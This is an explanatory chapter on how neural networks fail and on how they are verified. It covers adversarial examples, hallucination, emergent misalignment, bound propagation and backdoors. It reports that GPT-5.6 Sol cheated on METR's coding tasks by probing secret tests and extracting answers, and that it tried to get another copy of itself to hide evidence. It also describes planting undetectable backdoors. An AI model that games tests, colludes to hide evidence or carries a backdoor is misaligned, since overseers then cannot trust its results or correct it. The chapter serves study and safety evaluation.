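If a network is trained on delivery records from before the depot bought tall vans, its training data contains no heights above 3 metres, so training has not adjusted its weights for them. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the inputs in use a distribution shift. Unlike a rule base with no matching rule, an ordinary network returns an answer for any input with the right number of values, because it only does arithmetic. The dispatcher therefore gets a route for the tall van that looks as good as the others.

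A related fault is relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from the other. They scored the network on how reliably it ranked X-rays with pneumonia above those without, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

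Sorting the X-rays by hospital, without looking at any lungs, would have scored 0.86 on the first two. The researchers also found that a network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The pneumonia network could therefore have relied on the hospital, though this doesn't prove that it did. Relying on the hospital would have raised its score in a test on new patients from the same hospitals.

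### Changing the input on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. A network with one unit shows how this is possible. It reads a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each of the 784 values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and answers "pedestrian" if the total is above zero.

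Suppose an image scores 1.2. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02, about five shades out of 256, and lightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.002, but all 784 together lower it by 1.57, to −0.37. This flips the answer, though the picture looks almost the same.

If the directions of the changes were random, most would cancel out and the total would typically move by about 0.06. Engineers could therefore add random noise to test images for weeks without finding the failure.

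Larger networks have many layers, but an attacker who has the weights can work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value with the same calculation that training uses for each weight. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this method on a photograph that a network had identified as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. They changed each value by about one brightness level, too little for a person to see, and the network then identified the animal as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

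Developers can add altered images to the training data, which makes attacks harder but not impossible. Some tools can prove that no change below a stated size will alter the network's answer for a particular image. Attackers can also succeed with unusual but legal inputs, as when weak players beat strong Go programs by steering them into odd positions.

### Exploiting the score

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the depot rewards a program for each parcel marked "delivered", and the program can edit the records, training will favour editing the records. Researchers call this reward hacking. The ambulance bay example shows the same fault in the route planner's objective. The depot can read that objective, but not what the network has learned.

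In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had difficulty with this kind of behaviour when it tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

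METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task did not allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

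| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest estimate is about the same as that for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting the attempts as failures underestimates the model if it could have done the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes overestimates it if it could not. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It relied instead on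 other scores that OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The test cannot show what in the model's training led to the cheating, and METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often it cheats. METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because OpenAI noticed and reported incidents, which suggests that it would notice worse ones. But in one of those incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR would therefore worry more if a later model seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. An outside test before release cannot determine whether such a model has improved or only learned to hide its misbehavior.

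METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, and the published result is unflattering to OpenAI.

### The right score and the wrong goal

Training can also go wrong when the scoring has no loopholes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded a network only for getting the coin, which in training was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the network generally ignored it and still ran to the end.

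The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same score on every training level, so training could not favour one over the other. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a loss of skill because the network still jumped over obstacles competently on its way to the wrong place.

The researchers could have avoided the problem by moving the coin around during training, but only if they had thought of that ambiguity beforehand. Krakovna and Kramar's argument about agents that never encounter shutdown in training depends on the same gap in what the training covered.

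### Fluent false statements

Language models sometimes produce false statements in confident, fluent prose, which researchers call hallucinations. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives a statistical explanation of why pretraining leads to such errors, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

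Their argument uses the language model as a judge of whether an answer is valid. Suppose each question has $|V|$ valid answers and $|E|$ wrong ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The judge accepts an answer if the model would give it with a probability above $1/|E|$. Now test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid answers as they occur in the training text and half wrong answers picked at random. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share it misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and let $\text{err}$ be the share of wrong answers when the model answers questions itself. Then

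$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the model gives each wrong answer that the judge accepts a probability above $1/|E|$, while the test mixture gives it only half of $1/|E|$. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted answers and their total frequency in the training text. Pretraining reduces this difference towards zero. If the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.01, at least 20 − 0.5 − 1 = 18.5 per cent of the model's answers are wrong.

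The bound is low for spelling because the judge can learn the patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know one only from the text. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get about 20 per cent or more wrong. This is because a sample with many one-off items is probably missing many others. The full theorem also subtracts a correction for sample size, about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

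The theorem applies to models straight after pretraining. A program that looks answers up in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, so hallucination is not inevitable in general. The count of one-off facts also does not predict that models often invent references, since most books and articles are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which is plausible but is a separate explanation.

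Post-training is supposed to remove false statements, and it does remove many. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest survive because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of success beats admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined are scored as simply right or wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the results of two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The last column adds what they would have scored if each wrong answer cost a point:

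| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out ahead, though it was wrong nearly three times as often.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a remedy for hallucination on four leading models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 per cent of the questions to 14, but accuracy also fell from 49 per cent to 42, so a developer seeking a high place in the rankings would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the remedy improved every model's score, whatever the penalty for errors.

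"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that tests should routinely state how sure a model must be before it answers. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3 and declining scores 0. At exactly 75 per cent, the expected gain from answering is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so a model that is less sure should decline.

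The account shows convincingly that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them by experiment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the account. It found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

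Current models vary a great deal in how often they decline to answer. In the October 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68 per cent of questions correctly, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model that answered half the questions correctly and had a rate of 4 per cent would answer 2 per cent of all the questions wrongly.

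### Retraining that disturbs other behaviour

Developers usually change what a network does by training it further on examples of the new behaviour, which is called fine-tuning. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training aimed at one can alter others.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an extreme failure in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, against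 none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave harmful answers about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues compared the model with others trained on secure code, and with models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for purposes such as teaching. Neither kind behaved like the first model, so the security holes alone cannot explain the result. The researchers suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters, since a programmer who hides flaws from a customer is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

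Testers could easily miss the change. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers more often when asked to format their answers as Python code, like the training examples. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave harmful answers only in that format.

Later work has narrowed the finding considerably. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight questions were chosen because they produced striking answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6 per cent. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, and compared models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. When one sentence began with being betrayed by a trusted person, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with ending the friendship, and the insecure-code version with going after the person with a gun.

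Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve openly available models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both of their training runs. But researchers cited by Betley and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice instead of insecure code.

The two groups also disagree about whether stopping fine-tuning early would help. Betley and colleagues doubted it, because a model with 32 billion weights kept improving at coding after its harmful answers had begun to increase. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the seven training runs in which open models became misaligned, stopping just before the effect appeared kept an average of 93 per cent of the coding skill, with a range of 75 to 100 per cent. That makes early stopping a useful precaution for large models, but a developer has to test for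 misalignment throughout training to know when to stop, and those tests cover only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

Other researchers question how stable the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of that improvement depended on the length of the answers in the training data, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions chosen and the program that judges the answers, and that a test can wrongly classify a damaged model as malicious. Two models with the same overall rate may also misbehave in quite different ways.

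The cause is also uncertain. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work that found patterns of activity inside models that resembled a "misaligned persona". These patterns predicted the harmful answers and could be used to control them. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that such internal signs are stable. Whatever the mechanism, a developer who fine-tunes a model can't assume that only the intended behaviour has changed.

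### Finding and fixing a fault

An error in an expert system or a graph search, such as a stray condition in a rule, as in Boston, or a closed road on a map, is easy to understand once somebody finds it. When a neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian, an engineer can list every multiplication that led to the answer, but none of them is a mistake in that sense. She can look for a pattern in the failures, such as rain or unusual clothing, and add training data to match, but she can't be sure that she has found the cause.

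She also cannot rely on the network to flag its doubtful cases. Many networks attach a probability to each answer, and a person could check only the answers below 90 per cent if those probabilities were accurate. On multiple-choice questions, answers that GPT-4 rated 70 per cent likely after pretraining were right about 70 per cent of the time, but its probabilities became much less accurate after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues found that all four models in their 2026 test answered too readily even when told that a mistake would lose them 3 or 9 points, and each would have scored higher by declining every question.

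Every copy of a network has the same weights, so an altered road sign that fools one car is likely to fool every car running that version. Rule bases and maps have the same weakness, since a wrong bridge height misleads every van that uses the map. The map company can correct that number without changing anything else on the map, but a network's developer has to retrain it, send out new weights and test the old behaviour again.

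### Why engineers use them anyway

A rule works only for cases its author described, and for many tasks nobody can write that description. Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for "pedestrian", for example, leaves out wheelchair users. A network trained on enough varied photographs can recognise a woman in a wheelchair half hidden behind a parked van, even if its training data contains no such scene.

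Neural networks first came into wide use because of their accuracy on images. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. A neural network missed it 15.3 per cent of the time, while the best competing entry, which relied on image features that people had designed, missed it 26.2 per cent of the time.

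## What can be proved about a neural network

An attacker needs only one small change to an image that makes a network misread it, but a proof has to rule out every change up to a stated size. If each pixel of a 28 by 28 grey image may move by up to two shades either way, it has five possible values, and the image has $5^{784}$ versions, or about $10^{548}$, which is far too many to try. However, each unit in a network does only simple arithmetic, so a tool that has the weights can calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once. This method is called bound propagation.

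### Calculating with ranges

Take a network with one input, $x$, and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

When $x = 0.4$, the first unit outputs 0.4 and the other outputs 0 because its total is negative. When $x = -0.4$, the outputs swap, so $y$ is the distance of $x$ from 0. For any $x$ from −1 to 1, $y$ is at most 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a lowest and a highest value for every unit. Both ReLUs range from 0 to 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is true but loose, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, when one of them is always 0. Interval bounds therefore could not prove a specification that $y$ stays below 1.5, although it is true. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) calls an approximation of this kind sound if it includes every value in the original set. Interval bounds are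 sound in this sense, so they never prove a false specification.

Linear bounds preserve information about how each unit depends on $x$. Between −1 and 1, the graph of a ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so $\text{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$. When the tool adds these bounds, $x$ cancels out, giving $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) \le 1$, which is the exact maximum.

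The tool can also split the range at $x = 0$ and treat the halves separately. The second unit is always 0 on the right half, and the first is always 0 on the left half. Even interval bounds then give 1 on each half.

### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds are not always exact. Suppose another network computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

and the specification requires $z$ to stay below 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5. To bound $z$ from above, the tool needs an upper line for the first unit and a lower line for the second, since it subtracts the second. A ReLU is never less than half its input, so $z \le (x+1)/2 - (x-0.5)/2 = 0.75$. No other choice of lower line does better, so the tool cannot yet tell whether the specification holds.

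It then splits at $x = 0$. When $x \le 0$, both units output 0, so $z = 0$. When $x \ge 0$, the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs at least $x - 0.5$, so $z \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. Both halves meet the specification.

| Method | Upper bound on $y$ (true maximum 1) | Upper bound on $z$ (true maximum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Lines | 1 | 0.75 |
| Split at 0, then lines | 1 | 0.5 |

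In branch and bound, a verification tool picks a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes bounds for each. It drops a case once the bounds prove the specification there, and splits the others again. It stops when no cases are left or when it finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification.

With $n$ undecided ReLUs there can be $2^n$ cases, so 300 give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Tools usually avoid checking most of these, because a good bound settles many cases at once and many ReLUs keep the same sign throughout a small range of inputs. A larger range leaves more ReLUs undecided. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect on a network with 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. For one input, the tool took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 would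 alter the network's advice, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also showed that a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Their argument turns a logical formula into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the clause "A or B or not C". The network computes $1 - C$ for "not C", and then

$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (A + B + (1 - C))\big),$$

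which is 1 if any of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A last unit adds up the results for all the clauses. If there are 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A method that quickly answered every such question about networks would therefore also solve the logic problem that makes large rule bases hard to check.

The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The published proof contains a small error because the units it adds to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accept 0.5. Requiring $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ to equal 0 fixes this by allowing only 0 and 1. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a corrected proof in 2021. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it does not predict how long it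 will take to verify a particular network.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, in which each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers thirteen tools, up from seven the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

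The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In the main part of the competition it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent), proving the specification in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The 94 per cent figure makes the field look more advanced than it is, because 1,080 of the problems concern networks with only about 4,000 weights. However, the organisers and contributors left many easy problems out of some of the other sets.

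The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights and takes 150,528 input values. Five years earlier, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) put the limit for methods based on bounds at about a million units. But the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some problems involve networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, so a tool can divide the input range into small pieces. Some problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change.

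Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two image-recognising transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers, and they classify only about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. Their contributors kept them small because larger ones are so hard to verify. A language model with 70 billion weights is about a million times larger.

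### The price of a guarantee

Researchers most often try to prove a property called local robustness. Katz and colleagues define a network as locally robust at an input, for a distance $\delta$, if it gives the same answer for every input in which no value differs from the original by more than $\delta$. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and at which a tool has proved it locally robust.

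One contributor to the competition trained six networks for high certified accuracy. Certified training adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the images correctly and its calculated bounds stay tight. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A distance of 2/255 means that each colour value may change by at most two of its 255 steps.

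| Images and distance | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

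Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A developer who wants a guarantee at 2/255 loses more than 10 percentage points of that accuracy before proving anything. At 8/255, a change that most people would hardly notice, the standard network misclassifies more than two images in five, and the guarantee covers about one image in three.

The undecided cases also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy. But if it is robust on every undecided image, its true robust accuracy is 60.28 + 14.33 = 74.61 per cent, while the standard network can reach at most 72.62 per cent, so nobody knows which of the two is more robust. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ran out of time, and these used nearly 35 days of computing time.

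### Mistakes in the verifiers

A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, but a verifier is a program and can contain bugs. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted one wrong result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply a valid one, so they do not show how many proofs were false. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong results, and its developer mentions a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. SobolBox bases its conclusions on samples and does not claim to be sound.

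Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof usually goes undetected unless another tool finds a real counterexample. The organisers therefore include problems whose answers they know. One set consists of logical formulas turned into networks, much as in the proof by Katz and colleagues, and another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

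Vibecheck, the tool that came second, had no wrong results in the organisers' count, although a language model wrote its code. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the tool is sound, because the organisers do not know the right answer to most problems. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply a proof that a separate checker can confirm, just as a route planner can supply a certificate with its route.

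Even a correct verifier may analyze a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many verifiers treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two computers that add the same values in a different order can therefore assign different classes to an image close to the border between two classes.

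Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result against other tools. They ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently in another.

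### How little local robustness covers

A network can be locally robust and still wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust at any distance. Certified accuracy counts only robust answers that are also correct, but it covers only the test images and their immediate surroundings. A new photograph from a car's camera almost certainly lies outside those regions.

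Ordinary changes also tend to fall outside the distance. If a picture shifts one pixel to the right, a pixel at the edge of a dark coat may change from black to white, a change of 255 steps when the distance is two. Rain, dusk and a different camera change many pixels by more than two steps too.

Katz and colleagues also consider global robustness, which requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs. To check it, a tool has to analyse two copies of the network at once, and so twice as many ReLUs, over the full range of inputs. The team could do this only for small networks. A strict version would also be undesirable for a classifier, because its answer has to change somewhere between an image of a clear 3 and an image of a clear 8.

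Researchers have tried to state more realistic properties. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements in a room as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate distorted images of handwritten digits, so the proof covers every distortion that the second network can produce. Validation has to check whether those distortions resemble real ones.

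Proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs with a clear meaning. For example, one set of problems concerns control systems with two to six measured quantities, where the specification has to hold for every state within the stated limits. A proof therefore covers the states that testing at sample points would leave unchecked.

### Guarantees from random noise

Bound propagation becomes harder as a network grows. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If somebody changes the original image slightly, the two sets of noisy copies overlap almost completely, so the most common answer cannot easily change. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave a tight version of this guarantee in 2019.

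The guarantee is a distance. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top answer has a probability $p$ above one half, then no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

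Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on ImageNet photographs at a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, that distance changes each by only about a third of one brightness step, although an attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels. The program can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, which was 99.9 per cent in their experiments. They ran the network 100,000 times per image to obtain each guarantee. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed program, so a car that runs the original network once per image gets no benefit from it.

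### Transformers and language models

Researchers have applied bound propagation to text for years. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes certificates for older networks that read a sentence one word at a time, and DeepT, a later tool for transformers.

The main obstacle in a transformer is a step called attention. The network divides its input into tokens, which are word fragments in a text or patches in an image. For each token, it scores how relevant the others are and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of token $j$, with score $s_j$, is

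$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}.$$

Each share depends on every score, so a separate bound on each share loses a lot of information.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. Given a lower and an upper limit for each score, it finds the lowest possible value of a weighted sum of the shares, which the paper proves always occurs when each score is at one of its limits. For two tokens with scores between 0 and 1, the second token's share is lowest, at 27 per cent, when its own score is 0 and the other's is 1. With 128 tokens there are $2^{128}$ combinations of limits, but after sorting the tokens by weight the verifier has to try only 129.

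The improvement was large on easy problems. For a small transformer that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the older bounds certified 20.3 per cent of cases and the new ones certified 77.8 per cent, at a distance of 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On all ten digits, at the smaller distance of 0.02, the rate rose only from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent. In a test on artificial data, the new method certified 18 per cent of cases with four tokens and none with 32 or more, while language models routinely process thousands. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no method can get a tighter bound from the score limits alone, so further progress depends on tracking how the scores vary together.

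Some proofs about language cover only a small network at the end of a larger system. In one set of competition problems, a much larger model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights uses them to classify whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The contributors reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifiers had to prove that the small network gives the right answer throughout the box. The proof does not cover the larger model, so a rewording that nobody tried may land outside the box.

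*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) obtains guarantees about complete language models with 4 to 70 billion weights. For a single fixed prompt, it calculates bounds on the probability that the model's answer meets a rule. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer by one token and checks each finished answer against the rule.

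Suppose a prompt asks for a private email address, and BEAVER has so far found harmless answers with a total probability of 0.70 and answers that leak an address with a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.15 belongs to unfinished answers, so the probability of a harmless answer lies between 0.70 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9, so BEAVER can stop and classify the prompt as risky.

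The BEAVER paper tests five models on 300 prompts per task. Most prompts took about two minutes or less. On a task about toxic language, BEAVER certified Qwen3-4B as risky on 54 prompts and safe on 142, and Llama-3.3-70B as risky on 279 and safe on one. The prompts included instructions designed to provoke bad answers, so these numbers do not describe everyday use. BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that adds up the probabilities of randomly sampled answers. But when a model breaks the rule more than 10 per cent of the time, an ordinary random sample of a few hundred answers will usually reveal this with high confidence. In such cases, BEAVER's main advantages are that its bounds on the probability of breaking the rule are certain and that anyone with the model's weights can reproduce them.

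The guarantees are also narrow. BEAVER stopped every answer at 16 or 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, because the number of possible answers grows quickly with length. The rule for toxic language relies on another neural network's classification, so that network's mistakes become part of the specification. Each result covers only one prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens. To cover a range of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew a random sample and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts in the privacy task were risky.

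In two models that write out their reasoning before answering, 22 and 49 per cent of the lines of reasoning that contained a secure draft of the code led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky. A reviewer who approves the reasoning therefore can't assume that the final answer will follow it.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Understanding how a network works might make proofs about it shorter, because a proof could then treat many inputs alike. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 with small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. There are about 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can test them all. The researchers could compare that check with shorter proofs based on explanations of the network's weights.

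"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents 102 proof strategies, each giving a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations of how the network works gave higher guaranteed minimums. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covered. Each has little effect, but a proof has to assume that their effects add up in the worst possible way. This problem probably gets worse in large models, because the errors can accumulate over more layers.

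*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a more theoretical approach, which matches types of transformer with simpler mathematical machines whose abilities are already well understood. This can show what a particular design is able to compute, but a further step is needed to establish what a trained model will do.

### Limits that better tools will not remove

Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange showed in 2024 that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer of a kind that theorists commonly study, whether some input leads to a given output. Those transformers calculate with unlimited precision and accept inputs of any length. If numbers have a fixed number of digits, as on real computers, an algorithm exists, but its running time can grow exponentially or worse. These results rule out a general tool that is guaranteed to settle every question about every transformer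 quickly, but they do not rule out proofs about individual models.

A dishonest supplier can also make a network hard to check. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described how to plant a backdoor using a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The altered network behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives whatever answer the supplier wants. The supplier can hide the signature in tiny changes to an image.

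A customer who can only run the network will practically never find such an input, however long she tests. A sound verifier could not prove the network robust, because it isn't. A verifier that always found the counterexample quickly could be used to forge signatures, so any sound verifier would have to run out of time on some of these networks. Those timeouts would look like any of the 2,994 undecided checks on the competition's networks.

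For a simpler type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor even from someone with all the weights and the training data. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. They show that a malicious supplier could hide a backdoor, which is a good reason for customers to check who trained a network and how. They do not show that existing models contain backdoors.

### Testing when proof is out of reach

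Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that existing methods cannot give provable guarantees for such systems. That is too strong if it refers to local robustness, which tools do prove, but reasonable if it refers to safe behaviour on the road. They propose statistical guarantees instead, starting from the probability of failure in use:

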